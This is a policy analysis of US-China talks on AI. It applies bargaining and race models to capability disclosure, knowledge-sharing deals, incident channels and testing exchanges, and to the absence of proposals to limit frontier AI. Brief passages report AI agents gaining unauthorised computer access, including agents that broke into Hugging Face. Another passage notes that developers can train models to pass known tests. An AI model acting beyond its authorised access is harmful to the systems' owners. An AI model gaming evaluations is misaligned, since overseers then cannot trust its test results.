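### When knowing a rival's strength makes a race more dangerous

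Every strong government discussed so far has wanted its rival to know it was strong. But a strong government might prefer secrecy if the news would make its rival race harder. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled a race to build AI and found that, between bitter enemies, public knowledge of each side's capability could be more dangerous than secrecy. Their model assumed that the team with the best performance always won.

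Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed that assumption. In their model, each of two states has a capability *x* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a state down, so its performance is *x* − *s*. If a state is ahead in performance by *d*, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + e<sup>−*md*</sup>).

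The decisiveness of the race, *m*, determines how much a lead improves a state's chance of winning. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 percent chance when *m* is 1 and a 65 percent chance when *m* is 6, and it makes victory almost certain when *m* is 60. The winner deploys the technology, which causes a disaster for both states with probability 1 − *s*. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − η, where η measures the enmity between them.

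Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three conditions, in which each of two states knows neither side's capability, only its own, or both. The first condition is never more dangerous than the second, because a state that has no idea whether it is ahead cannot tell whether cutting corners would help. This condition is also the least realistic, since governments usually know something about their own programmes.

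A state that knows only its own capability takes fewer risks the stronger it is. In the most decisive races, if capabilities are spread evenly from zero upwards, a state with capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/(1 + η), up to a maximum of 1. When both capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is instead the gap between them divided by η, again up to 1. With η at 0.9, disclosure can raise or lower the chance of disaster.

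| Capabilities of the two states | Chance of disaster if each knows only its own | Chance of disaster if both know both |
|---|---|---|
| 1.90 and 1.81 (strong and close) | 0% | 90% |
| 0.95 and 0.05 (weaker and far apart) | 50% | 0% |

Two strong states that learn they are nearly level abandon safety to get ahead, while a leader that learns it is well ahead can be careful and still stay ahead. If capabilities can fall anywhere between 0 and 3, the average risk in these highly decisive races is 13 percent when capabilities are secret and 27 percent when they are public.

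In less decisive races, a small lead gains a state little, so close rivals have less reason to sacrifice safety to get ahead. In one simulation with capabilities between 0 and 1.44, public knowledge was the safer condition when *m* was below about 6.

The race for the atomic bomb shows how the decisiveness of a lead can change. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing key results. By 1942 the American and British governments were far more certain that a bomb was possible, and American spending on it rose sharply. If AI development follows a similar course, disclosing capability will be safer early on than when officials think a few weeks' lead will decide the race. Two governments may also disagree about which stage the race has reached.

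Emery-Xu and colleagues' other historical cases illustrate their model but don't test it. Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were producing missiles "like sausages". The United States, believing it was behind, built faster, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible disclosure might have prevented this race. But Soviet leaders would have had to prove that they were weak, which weak governments are the least likely to do. South Africa, by contrast, hid its nuclear weapons and did not provoke its rivals into a race.

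The model also leaves out agreements, and including them could reverse its policy implications. In the first row of the table, secrecy gives the leader 1 and its rival 0.1, while public knowledge gives them 0.1 and 0.01. Two governments that discovered they were this close would have much more to gain from a limit on AI than before. Disclosure would then make an agreement easier to reach, but it would also make failing to reach one more dangerous. A government that expects the talks to fail therefore has a legitimate reason to keep its capability secret, and one that is merely holding out for better terms can give the same reason.

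### Sharing knowledge in return for restraint

A leading country might also offer to share some of its knowledge in return for concessions. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, models this exchange on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that gave up nuclear weapons received help with civilian nuclear power. In the model, two states do research that brings immediate benefits but sometimes causes accidents that harm both. The first to accumulate enough knowledge makes a breakthrough that gives it a lasting advantage.

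Under the bargain, the follower stops its own research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the follower an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the bargain, both go back to what they would have done without it. The follower gets technology without paying for research, the leader is sure of reaching the breakthrough first, and both suffer fewer accidents.

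Cash would not work as well as shared knowledge. Once the follower had fallen far behind, it could not credibly threaten to start racing again, so the leader could stop paying. The follower can foresee this and would refuse the money. A steady supply of knowledge keeps the follower close enough to be a threat, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word.

When the immediate benefits of research are moderately high and the breakthrough is very valuable, the bargain requires a gap between the two states that is neither too small nor too large. In Stafford and Trager's main example, both states accept the bargain if the leader is two discoveries ahead. If the leader is one ahead, the follower would rather try to overtake. If the leader is three or more ahead, it would rather race.

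In the basic model, both states know the gap between them. If they didn't, a follower three discoveries behind would gain by claiming to be only two behind, so the leader would want proof. American estimates of the lead over China differ, and Chinese officials may have a different one. Disclosing capabilities could help by showing that the gap is in the right range, but it might equally show that it isn't.

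The bargain would probably appeal to neither government. It limits only the follower, so Beijing would have to accept the United States reaching the breakthrough first. Thorbecke reports in *AI armageddon looks different from China* that the Chinese minister of state security has called for global cooperation that does not let one country monopolise AI. Trump does not want to share the American lead, according to VOA. His government also accuses Chinese companies of copying American models through large-scale distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another (World Journal, *貝森特：別對美中AI監管抱持幻想*). If the accusation is true, Chinese companies already get some of the knowledge that the United States could have traded for restraint.

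*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) suggests that the two governments share AI research as one way to help keep the technology under human control. In Stafford and Trager's model, sharing gives the follower a reason to hold back only if it would stop when the follower breaks its promise. A one-off exchange, or research that anyone can read, gives no such reason.

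### Incident reports, testing methods and safety reports

The disclosures now planned or in use are more modest. They mostly concern danger and would tell either government little about the other's resolve.

| Measure | What it reveals about capability | What it reveals about danger | What it reveals about resolve | How it could delay a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Something, when an incident shows what a system can do | A good deal, if companies must report to their governments | Very little | A side that hears of many incidents abroad may wait for its rival to slow down |
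| Exchange of testing methods | Little, unless the results are included | Little at first, but later results become comparable | Very little | Either side can ask for another round of tests before it negotiates |
| Public safety reports by companies | Something about released models | Whatever the company chooses to include | Almost nothing, since companies write them | A rival can read them without giving anything in return |

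The technology analyst Paul Triolo told VOA that a likely reason to use the incident channel would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. The victim might notice the intrusion on its own, but it could learn from the report that nobody had ordered the attack. A government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident, so the victim would want to see logs. Those logs might reveal security weaknesses at the company involved. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

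He also points out that both governments would first need rules requiring their companies to report serious incidents, and then an agreed threshold for telling the other side. Without domestic rules, neither side could infer much from not receiving a message. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 50 percent chance of a serious incident in the United States in a given year, and Washington passes on everything it hears. If Washington hears of only one incident in five, a year without a message lowers Beijing's estimate to 44 percent. If it hears of nine in ten, the estimate falls to 9 percent.

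Unequal reporting rules could mislead both governments. If ten serious incidents happened in each country, but the channel carried eight American reports and two Chinese ones, American systems would look four times as dangerous. Beijing might decide to wait for a frightened American public to demand restraint, which would require no concession from China. Washington could respond by reporting less.

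Either government could also withhold reports to win concessions on other issues. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the American proposal left out export controls on chips. Keeping the two subjects separate makes it harder for Beijing to demand chips in exchange for a warning, though Beijing could still stop answering messages if Washington tightened the controls.

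The two governments may at first learn even less from exchanging testing methods, because a government can explain how it tests for dangerous behaviour without saying what it found. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two governments to share best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). World Journal notes that he made no commitment in the same speech to limit the technology. Shared methods could still reduce disagreements between the governments over what later results mean. The main drawback is that a developer who knows the tests can train a model to pass them.

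Developers find it hard to let rivals test their models, even within one country. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in the year to stress-test each other's public models. Such tests would have left out unreleased models, where a hidden lead is most likely to be. But when a company lets anyone download a model, outsiders can test it without permission. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites one such evaluation, which found that the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models did.

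Public reports can also show which dangers a country's experts take seriously. MacCarthy and Schonander mention guidance from a Chinese technical committee that realistically assessed the vulnerabilities of Chinese models. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that in September Chinese authorities released a third version of their AI Safety Governance Framework, which updates their list of risks and recommends safeguards.

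That month the Chinese minister of state security also published an essay on AI. Thorbecke reports that it listed threats to social stability first and cyber threats second, and did not mention human extinction. If Chinese leaders share his priorities, an American report about a model escaping control might worry them less than one about deepfakes. But the essay may reflect what Beijing wants the public to hear more than what its leaders fear.

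### Should American companies go first?

Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank in Beijing, has proposed that American companies disclose risks first. This order is defensible because American companies, if they are ahead, will probably discover new dangers first, and Chinese officials cannot weigh evidence they have not seen. Washington could also gain if the evidence made Beijing more worried about the race.

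Washington's gain from disclosure depends on what else the reports reveal. In the example above, Washington could get between 30 and 55 points from a deal before it disclosed anything, and between 30 and 70 if it convinced Beijing of the danger. Suppose the reports also help Chinese developers enough to raise China's chance of winning from 50 to 55 percent. Racing is then worth 35 to Beijing and 25 to Washington, so Washington could get between 25 and 65 from a deal. It might still get a better deal than it would have without disclosing, but racing would be worth less to it if the talks failed.

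Beijing could also read the reports, offer nothing in return and ask for more. Its request that American companies go first does not show which of these it intends, because a government worried about AI and one seeking American secrets could both make it. A company's disclosure would also reveal little to Beijing about how long Washington would hold out, unless Washington had ordered the disclosure over the company's objections.

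Disclosure between the United States and China has worked when the sender had little to lose. In September 2026 Calif, a small security company in California, published research showing how it had used AI tools to build an attack that took over accounts on the Chinese app WeChat. It had told WeChat's owner, Tencent, which quickly fixed the flaws. Calif risked little because the flaws were in another company's product. An American AI developer that reported a weakness in its own model would risk its reputation and might help its competitors.

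The companies could limit that risk by starting with one kind of danger, such as help with biological weapons, and leaving out details of how they train their models. They could then wait for Chinese developers to publish comparable results before moving to the next danger. If the Chinese reports included failures that outsiders had not already found, Beijing would have let its companies disclose information that a government interested only in American secrets would rather have kept private.

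## Whether private information explains the US-China talks on AI

The United States and China have held talks on AI since 2024, mostly about incidents, testing and military use. Private information about resolve could have delayed a limit on frontier AI only if both governments might want one, so it matters whether either has ever asked for one.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, after Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in San Francisco to hold the talks. Keaten and Chan report in *In first AI dialogue, US cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* that the Americans complained about "the misuse of AI" by China and others, and the Chinese rebuked them over "restrictions and pressure". The two presidents made their pledge on nuclear weapons in Lima that November. Little further cooperation followed before 2026, with China set on narrowing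 the American lead, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*.

Talks resumed when Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, though AI was a minor subject there. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* says that the leaders discussed technology only lightly and that neither government's readout explicitly mentioned competition over it. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), dated 17 May, opens with "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". It adds that the two countries will support each other as hosts of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in China and the G20 summit in the United States later in the year. Two days later, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, announced that the leaders had agreed to a dialogue on AI between the two governments.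 In Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), he says that they should promote AI's development and improve its governance.

After Xi's visit to Washington in September, the White House called the talks the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue, using the Trump administration's new name for AI. Their stated purpose was "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), and the next exchange was due by November. The governments also agreed on a channel for AI incidents, but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other.

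Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, warned that such dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Beijing was more welcoming, and on 28 September it described dialogue with the United States as an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times reports that he expected the governments to exchange testing practices and ways of keeping humans in command, but warned against illusions about their differences. Washington tightened its chip controls six days later.

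Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry, Xi urged coordination on AI risks and Trump called for cooperation on super intelligence. The ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent announced the pledge on human involvement in military decisions on 20 November.

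It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. VOA had reported that officials would probably hold it around the APEC summit. The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen, but VOA's later report on their meeting mentions no separate session of the dialogue. Washington may count the leaders' conversation as the exchange, or officials may have met without publicity or missed the date.

Trump and Xi should have another chance to discuss AI in December, when Ng expects them to meet at the G20 summit in Miami. A proposal to limit AI is unlikely at the summit itself, because the United States is the host and, as Stan reports, has asked the G20 not to govern the technology. The two leaders could still raise the subject in private, but they may have more urgent business because their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

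### Why nobody has opened bargaining over limits

Neither government has publicly proposed a limit on frontier AI. China has come closer to asking for international rules. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented an action plan for global AI governance and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. A year later Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards. Neither leader named a maximum level of computation or capability. Liu Chong's proposal that American companies be the first to disclose risks came from a state think tank and would not limit anyone's AI.

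Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that Trump announced "joint guardrails" after Shenzhen without explaining what they would restrict. The only restriction Bessent described covers how armies use AI, and would leave developers free to make it more capable. Even the mildest limit discussed so far, advance notice of large training runs, is missing, because the incident channel would be used to report accidents, not planned training.

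Either government may have sounded out the other in private, as American officials did in the test ban talks. But if neither has made an offer, they have not started to bargain over limits, and the models of delay do not directly describe their situation. In those models, the sides make offers or at least know which agreements they are choosing between. None explains why a government would make no offer when it could easily make one that suited it.

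One reason might be that proposing a limit makes a government look afraid of the race. If its rival then offers worse terms, each government would prefer the other to ask first. Fearon's attrition formula can be adapted to this case. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agreement is worth 0.45 a year to the government that asks for it and 0.55 to the one that waited, while racing is worth 0.30 to each. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the two agreements are worth 4.5 and 5.5 in total. Each government then proposes at a rate of

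*h* = (0.45 − 0.30) / (5.5 − 4.5) = 0.15 per year,

and the average wait until one of them does is 1 / (0.15 + 0.15), or 3.3 years. If asking first were less damaging, with values of 0.48 and 0.52, the average wait would be 1.1 years. As in Fearon's original, there are also equilibria in which one government asks immediately.

Private information about resolve matters here because it creates the penalty for making a proposal. If Beijing already knew exactly how much Washington feared the race, it would learn nothing about that fear from an American proposal.

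Officials and commentators on both sides have treated talks as a sign of who is winning. According to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, Bessent said in May that he did not think there would be discussions with China if China were leading the race. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese commentators gave the opposite explanation, that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. Bessent had an audience at home to reassure, and the commentators don't decide policy, but a leader who expected such reactions would have a reason to let the other side ask first.

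However, the two governments have made offers on other subjects where each might also hide how much it would tolerate. In 2026 they agreed on a Board of Trade and a framework for cutting tariffs on $30 billion of goods. At talks the weekend before the September summit, the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents, and the White House announced a channel within a week. Ignorance of each other's resolve therefore doesn't generally stop the two governments from opening negotiations. A proposal to limit AI may reveal more fear than a proposal to cut tariffs, but it would also require a much larger sacrifice, so any greater reluctance to propose AI limits may have nothing to do with resolve.

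### What each government would accept

Trump's public statements leave much room for doubt about his position. At APEC he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, as VOA reports. After the summit he said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

These statements are compatible if Trump objects to international institutions but would accept a deal with China alone. Kratsios's warning was about global governance, so it does not rule out such a deal either. Beijing would still have to guess how much Trump would concede. He might accept an agreement to test models before release, since it need not slow anyone down, but probably not a strict cap on training. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) notes that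 when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap but capable model in January 2025, Nvidia lost about $589 billion of market value in one day. Investors could well lose more if governments stopped companies from training larger models.

Trump may also not have decided what he would accept, just as Eisenhower perhaps had not decided how many test ban inspections he wanted. If so, Trump has no private information about his limit for China to discover. A specific Chinese proposal could still be useful, because his administration would have to decide how to answer it.

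China's position is equally hard to interpret. Xi has called for human control and common rules, but has not offered to slow Chinese developers. A leadership that feared AI could take this position, but so could one that wanted good relations with countries in the global South or hoped to slow the United States. Even a Chinese proposal to freeze AI at the current American level would reveal little, because Chinese companies could keep advancing until they reached it. An offer to stop at China's present level would be a costly signal, because China would be accepting second place.

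The absence of proposals is evidence that ignorance of resolve is not the main obstacle, but this evidence is weaker if governments fear that proposing a limit looks weak. Suppose that two governments held back only by ignorance of each other's resolve would have a 50 percent chance of publicly proposing a limit at each summit, and that governments with no bargaining range would have a 10 percent chance, perhaps because one of them wanted to impress the public. The chance of no proposal at the three summits of 2026 is then 12.5 percent if ignorance is the obstacle and 73 percent if there is no range. An observer who initially thought the two explanations equally likely should now give ignorance a probability of about 15 percent. But if fear of looking weak cut the first group's chance of proposing to 20 percent per summit, their chance of making no proposal at all three would be 51 percent,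 and the observer's estimate would fall only to 41 percent.

### Two governments that expect to win

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows. VOA reports his view that the United States has an advantage in AI but China is near enough to believe it can catch up. If so, each government may think it would gain more from racing than from any agreement the other would sign.

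American officials have been confident about the race, but not consistently. In April Bessent dismissed the idea that China was catching up quickly but put the American lead at only three to six months, according to the Miami Herald. In June he said the "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, according to *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). By November Trump was claiming to lead "by a lot", and Bessent told CNBC that China was probably many years behind in chips.

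Chinese commentators tend to think that American export controls will only push Chinese companies to become self-sufficient, according to Asia Times. The two sides therefore disagree about whether the controls will work, which affects how each judges its chance of winning.

In the 100-point example, this optimism would eliminate the bargaining range if it made the two governments' values for racing add up to 100 or more. The estimates in the table are invented.

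| Washington's estimate of its chance of winning | Beijing's estimate of its chance of winning | Harm each expects from the race | Value of racing to Washington and Beijing | Room for a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 20 points | 30 and 30 | 40 points |
| 70% | 50% | 20 points | 50 and 30 | 20 points |
| 50% | 50% | 5 points | 45 and 45 | 10 points |
| 70% | 50% | 5 points | 65 and 45 | None |

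Optimism and indifference to the danger each narrow the range of possible deals, but in this example only the two together leave no deal. McGuire's assessment therefore explains the lack of an agreement only if the two governments also see little harm in racing. Trump's description of AI as "almost completely good" suggests that he sees little. Chinese leaders' private estimates of that harm are harder to judge.

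This explanation overlaps with private information about capability. Washington may be confident because it has seen American models that companies have not released, and Beijing because it knows more than outsiders about its own chip production. In that case, evidence could restore the bargaining range. If Chinese factories failed to make competitive chips over the next two years, Beijing might become less confident of winning and accept terms it would refuse now. But the governments may instead have much the same evidence about export controls and interpret it differently, in which case sharing data might not help.

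Dodge and Hochberg give a more fundamental reason for refusing a deal. They argue that China wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat and because it is behind and would benefit from slowing everyone else. In their view, American courts would make American companies comply with a treaty, while the Communist Party would protect Chinese companies that broke it. They also consider verification almost impossible, since the same model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign with no visible change for inspectors to find. They want the United States to deny China chips, manufacturing tools and cloud access, and to develop AI as quickly as possible. They cite estimates that the American advantage in these inputs will halve in five to ten years.

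If Washington expected China to cheat, it would be right to refuse an unmonitored deal. In the earlier breakout example, such a deal was worth 50 − 45*p*, where *p* is the chance of cheating, and racing was worth 30. A government should therefore refuse the deal if it thinks *p* is above 44 percent. Dodge and Hochberg evidently think the chance that China would cheat is far higher.

Dodge and Hochberg's account of China's motives is less convincing. If Beijing expected to gain so much from a limit it could secretly ignore, it should have been eager to propose one, but so far it has asked only for general rules and cooperation. They could reply that the new organisation is meant to prepare the way for stricter rules, or that Beijing knows Washington would refuse a limit.

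Dodge and Hochberg's objection to verification, like Fujimoto and Benz's, is weaker against a cap on training, which inspectors could check by looking for large collections of chips. Dodge and Hochberg's own proposal to control chips already in circulation also requires knowing where those chips are. But export controls don't need China's consent to inspections, so they could be feasible where a treaty was not. The evasion that Dodge and Hochberg describe is a problem for both export controls and a training cap. In one case, prosecutors in Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. A Reuters review also found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services.

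Dodge and Hochberg's historical evidence also suggests that enforcement can fail even when monitoring works. They note that the other parties to the Treaty of Versailles knew Germany was violating it but lacked the political will to respond. To enforce limits on AI, a government would likewise need to be willing to resume racing after it caught a violation.

The administration shares Dodge and Hochberg's wish to stay ahead and to restrict China's chips, but it has not fully adopted their policy. They regard multilateral governance as "a diversion at best", while Trump says he wants to work with Xi on regulation. Their paper shows that some American experts see no acceptable deal, but it is weak evidence of how much Trump would accept.

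### Cheating, domestic politics and doubts about the danger

Fear of cheating could reasonably explain why there is no cap, because the methods for checking one are unfinished. But by Fearon's test, leaders held back by this fear should be looking for better monitoring. Bessent's speech and the September announcements concern testing and incidents, not ways to count chips or confirm how companies train models. American officials have also explained their reluctance mainly by citing the need to stay ahead and avoid global governance. Fear of cheating may still be why nobody has considered a limit worth proposing.

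In a clip from 20 November included in CBS News' *Transcript* (2026), Trump says he will not allow data centres to go to other countries because China would take them all. This policy could make enforcement harder, because Plan A could not use data centres in third countries as a safeguard against cheating and would have to depend on kill switches. Bessent said in the same interview that he had not yet discussed the idea with Trump, so it may not become policy.

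Domestic politics would matter most if leaders wanted a limit that others at home refused to accept. But Trump himself speaks against slowing down, so there is no need to suppose that Congress or investors are restraining him. A limit does face opposition in Congress, where Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called China the "supervillain" of the AI contest. Bessent has said that Democrats' plans to slow the building of AI infrastructure alarmed investors before and after the midterm elections, which gives the administration another reason to avoid a limit.

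The new Congress will provide a partial test of whether Trump's own views explain his refusal better than opposition from Congress does. VOA quotes the Democratic representative Yassamin Ansari, who wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence, as saying that it cannot wait until 2027. She is only one representative, but if many more Democrats take up her demand and Trump continues to refuse, his own views will look like the better explanation. No comparable evidence is available about disagreements among Chinese leaders.

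Uncertainty about the danger may help explain why the talks began. Bessent talked about guardrails in May, soon after Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased Mythos model had found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities. The September agreement came after nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Governments that had come to fear such incidents would want a way to report them. But both leaders had agreed to a dialogue in May, before the Hugging Face attack, and the record does not show whether the attack changed either government's plans.

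These events have not produced a proposal to limit AI. Officials may think the danger comes from weak security, which companies can fix, or from the other country's models. Bessent has said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models is for American companies to stay at the frontier, so evidence of danger can also strengthen the case for racing. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's CSET told VOA that the most realistic first step was a conversation about how each country sees the risks. If he is right, the two governments may not yet know whether they disagree about the danger.

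### How well each explanation fits

Most of the evidence fits more than one explanation.

| Observation | Explanations it fits | Explanation it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Neither government publicly proposed a limit at three summits in 2026 | No bargaining range, fear of cheating, or reluctance to ask first | Screening, which begins with an offer |
| They agreed quickly on an incident channel | All of them, since the channel limits nothing | The idea that hidden resolve prevents any agreement on AI |
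| Trump opposes global regulation but welcomes moderate rules | Hidden resolve, domestic pressure, or a president who has not decided | None |
| Xi calls for safety but has not offered to slow down | Hidden resolve, or a wish to slow the leader | None |
| American officials claim a lead, and Chinese commentators expect controls to fail | No bargaining range, private information about capability, or bluffing | Hard bargaining between governments that agree about the race |
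| Neither has publicly sought ways to verify a cap | No bargaining range | Fear of cheating as the only obstacle |
| Talks resumed as AI systems became better at hacking | Shared uncertainty about the danger, or pressure to be seen to act | None |

The most likely explanation for the absence of bargaining is that the two leaderships see no limit on capability that both would prefer to racing. This would explain why neither has proposed a limit or shown interest in verification, and why they have easily agreed on measures that slow nobody down. The explanation warrants moderate confidence at best, because it relies heavily on public statements, and a government hiding its fear would make the same statements. A record of either leadership privately preparing terms for a limit would be strong evidence against it.

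Private information about capability probably contributes by letting both governments expect to do well in the race. This explanation would be more likely if one government changed its position after learning how advanced the other's models or chips were, and less likely if both kept their positions after seeing the same evidence.

Private information about resolve is a weaker explanation. It may make each government reluctant to ask first, but the public record contains no series of offers that would let us infer more. The best evidence for this view would be internal papers showing that officials had drafted a proposal and withheld it for fear of looking weak. The record doesn't support hard bargaining any better, because neither side has stated any terms to hold out for.

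Fear of cheating would probably become the main obstacle if the governments began to discuss a strict cap. Domestic opposition and shared uncertainty seem to be reasons for caution, but neither seems sufficient to explain the talks by itself. Domestic opposition would become a more plausible explanation if leaders rejected a draft their officials had negotiated, and shared uncertainty would become more plausible if both governments asked for research before discussing thresholds.

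Proposing advance notice of large training runs would be a fairly easy way to learn more. Officials could raise the idea informally in the dialogue, so neither leader would appear to be asking. A counteroffer would suggest that the two governments had something to bargain over, and a demand to inspect training records would suggest fear of cheating. A flat refusal would be harder to interpret. It would support the view that no bargaining range exists, but a government might also refuse because the size and timing of its companies' training runs would reveal how far ahead or behind they were.
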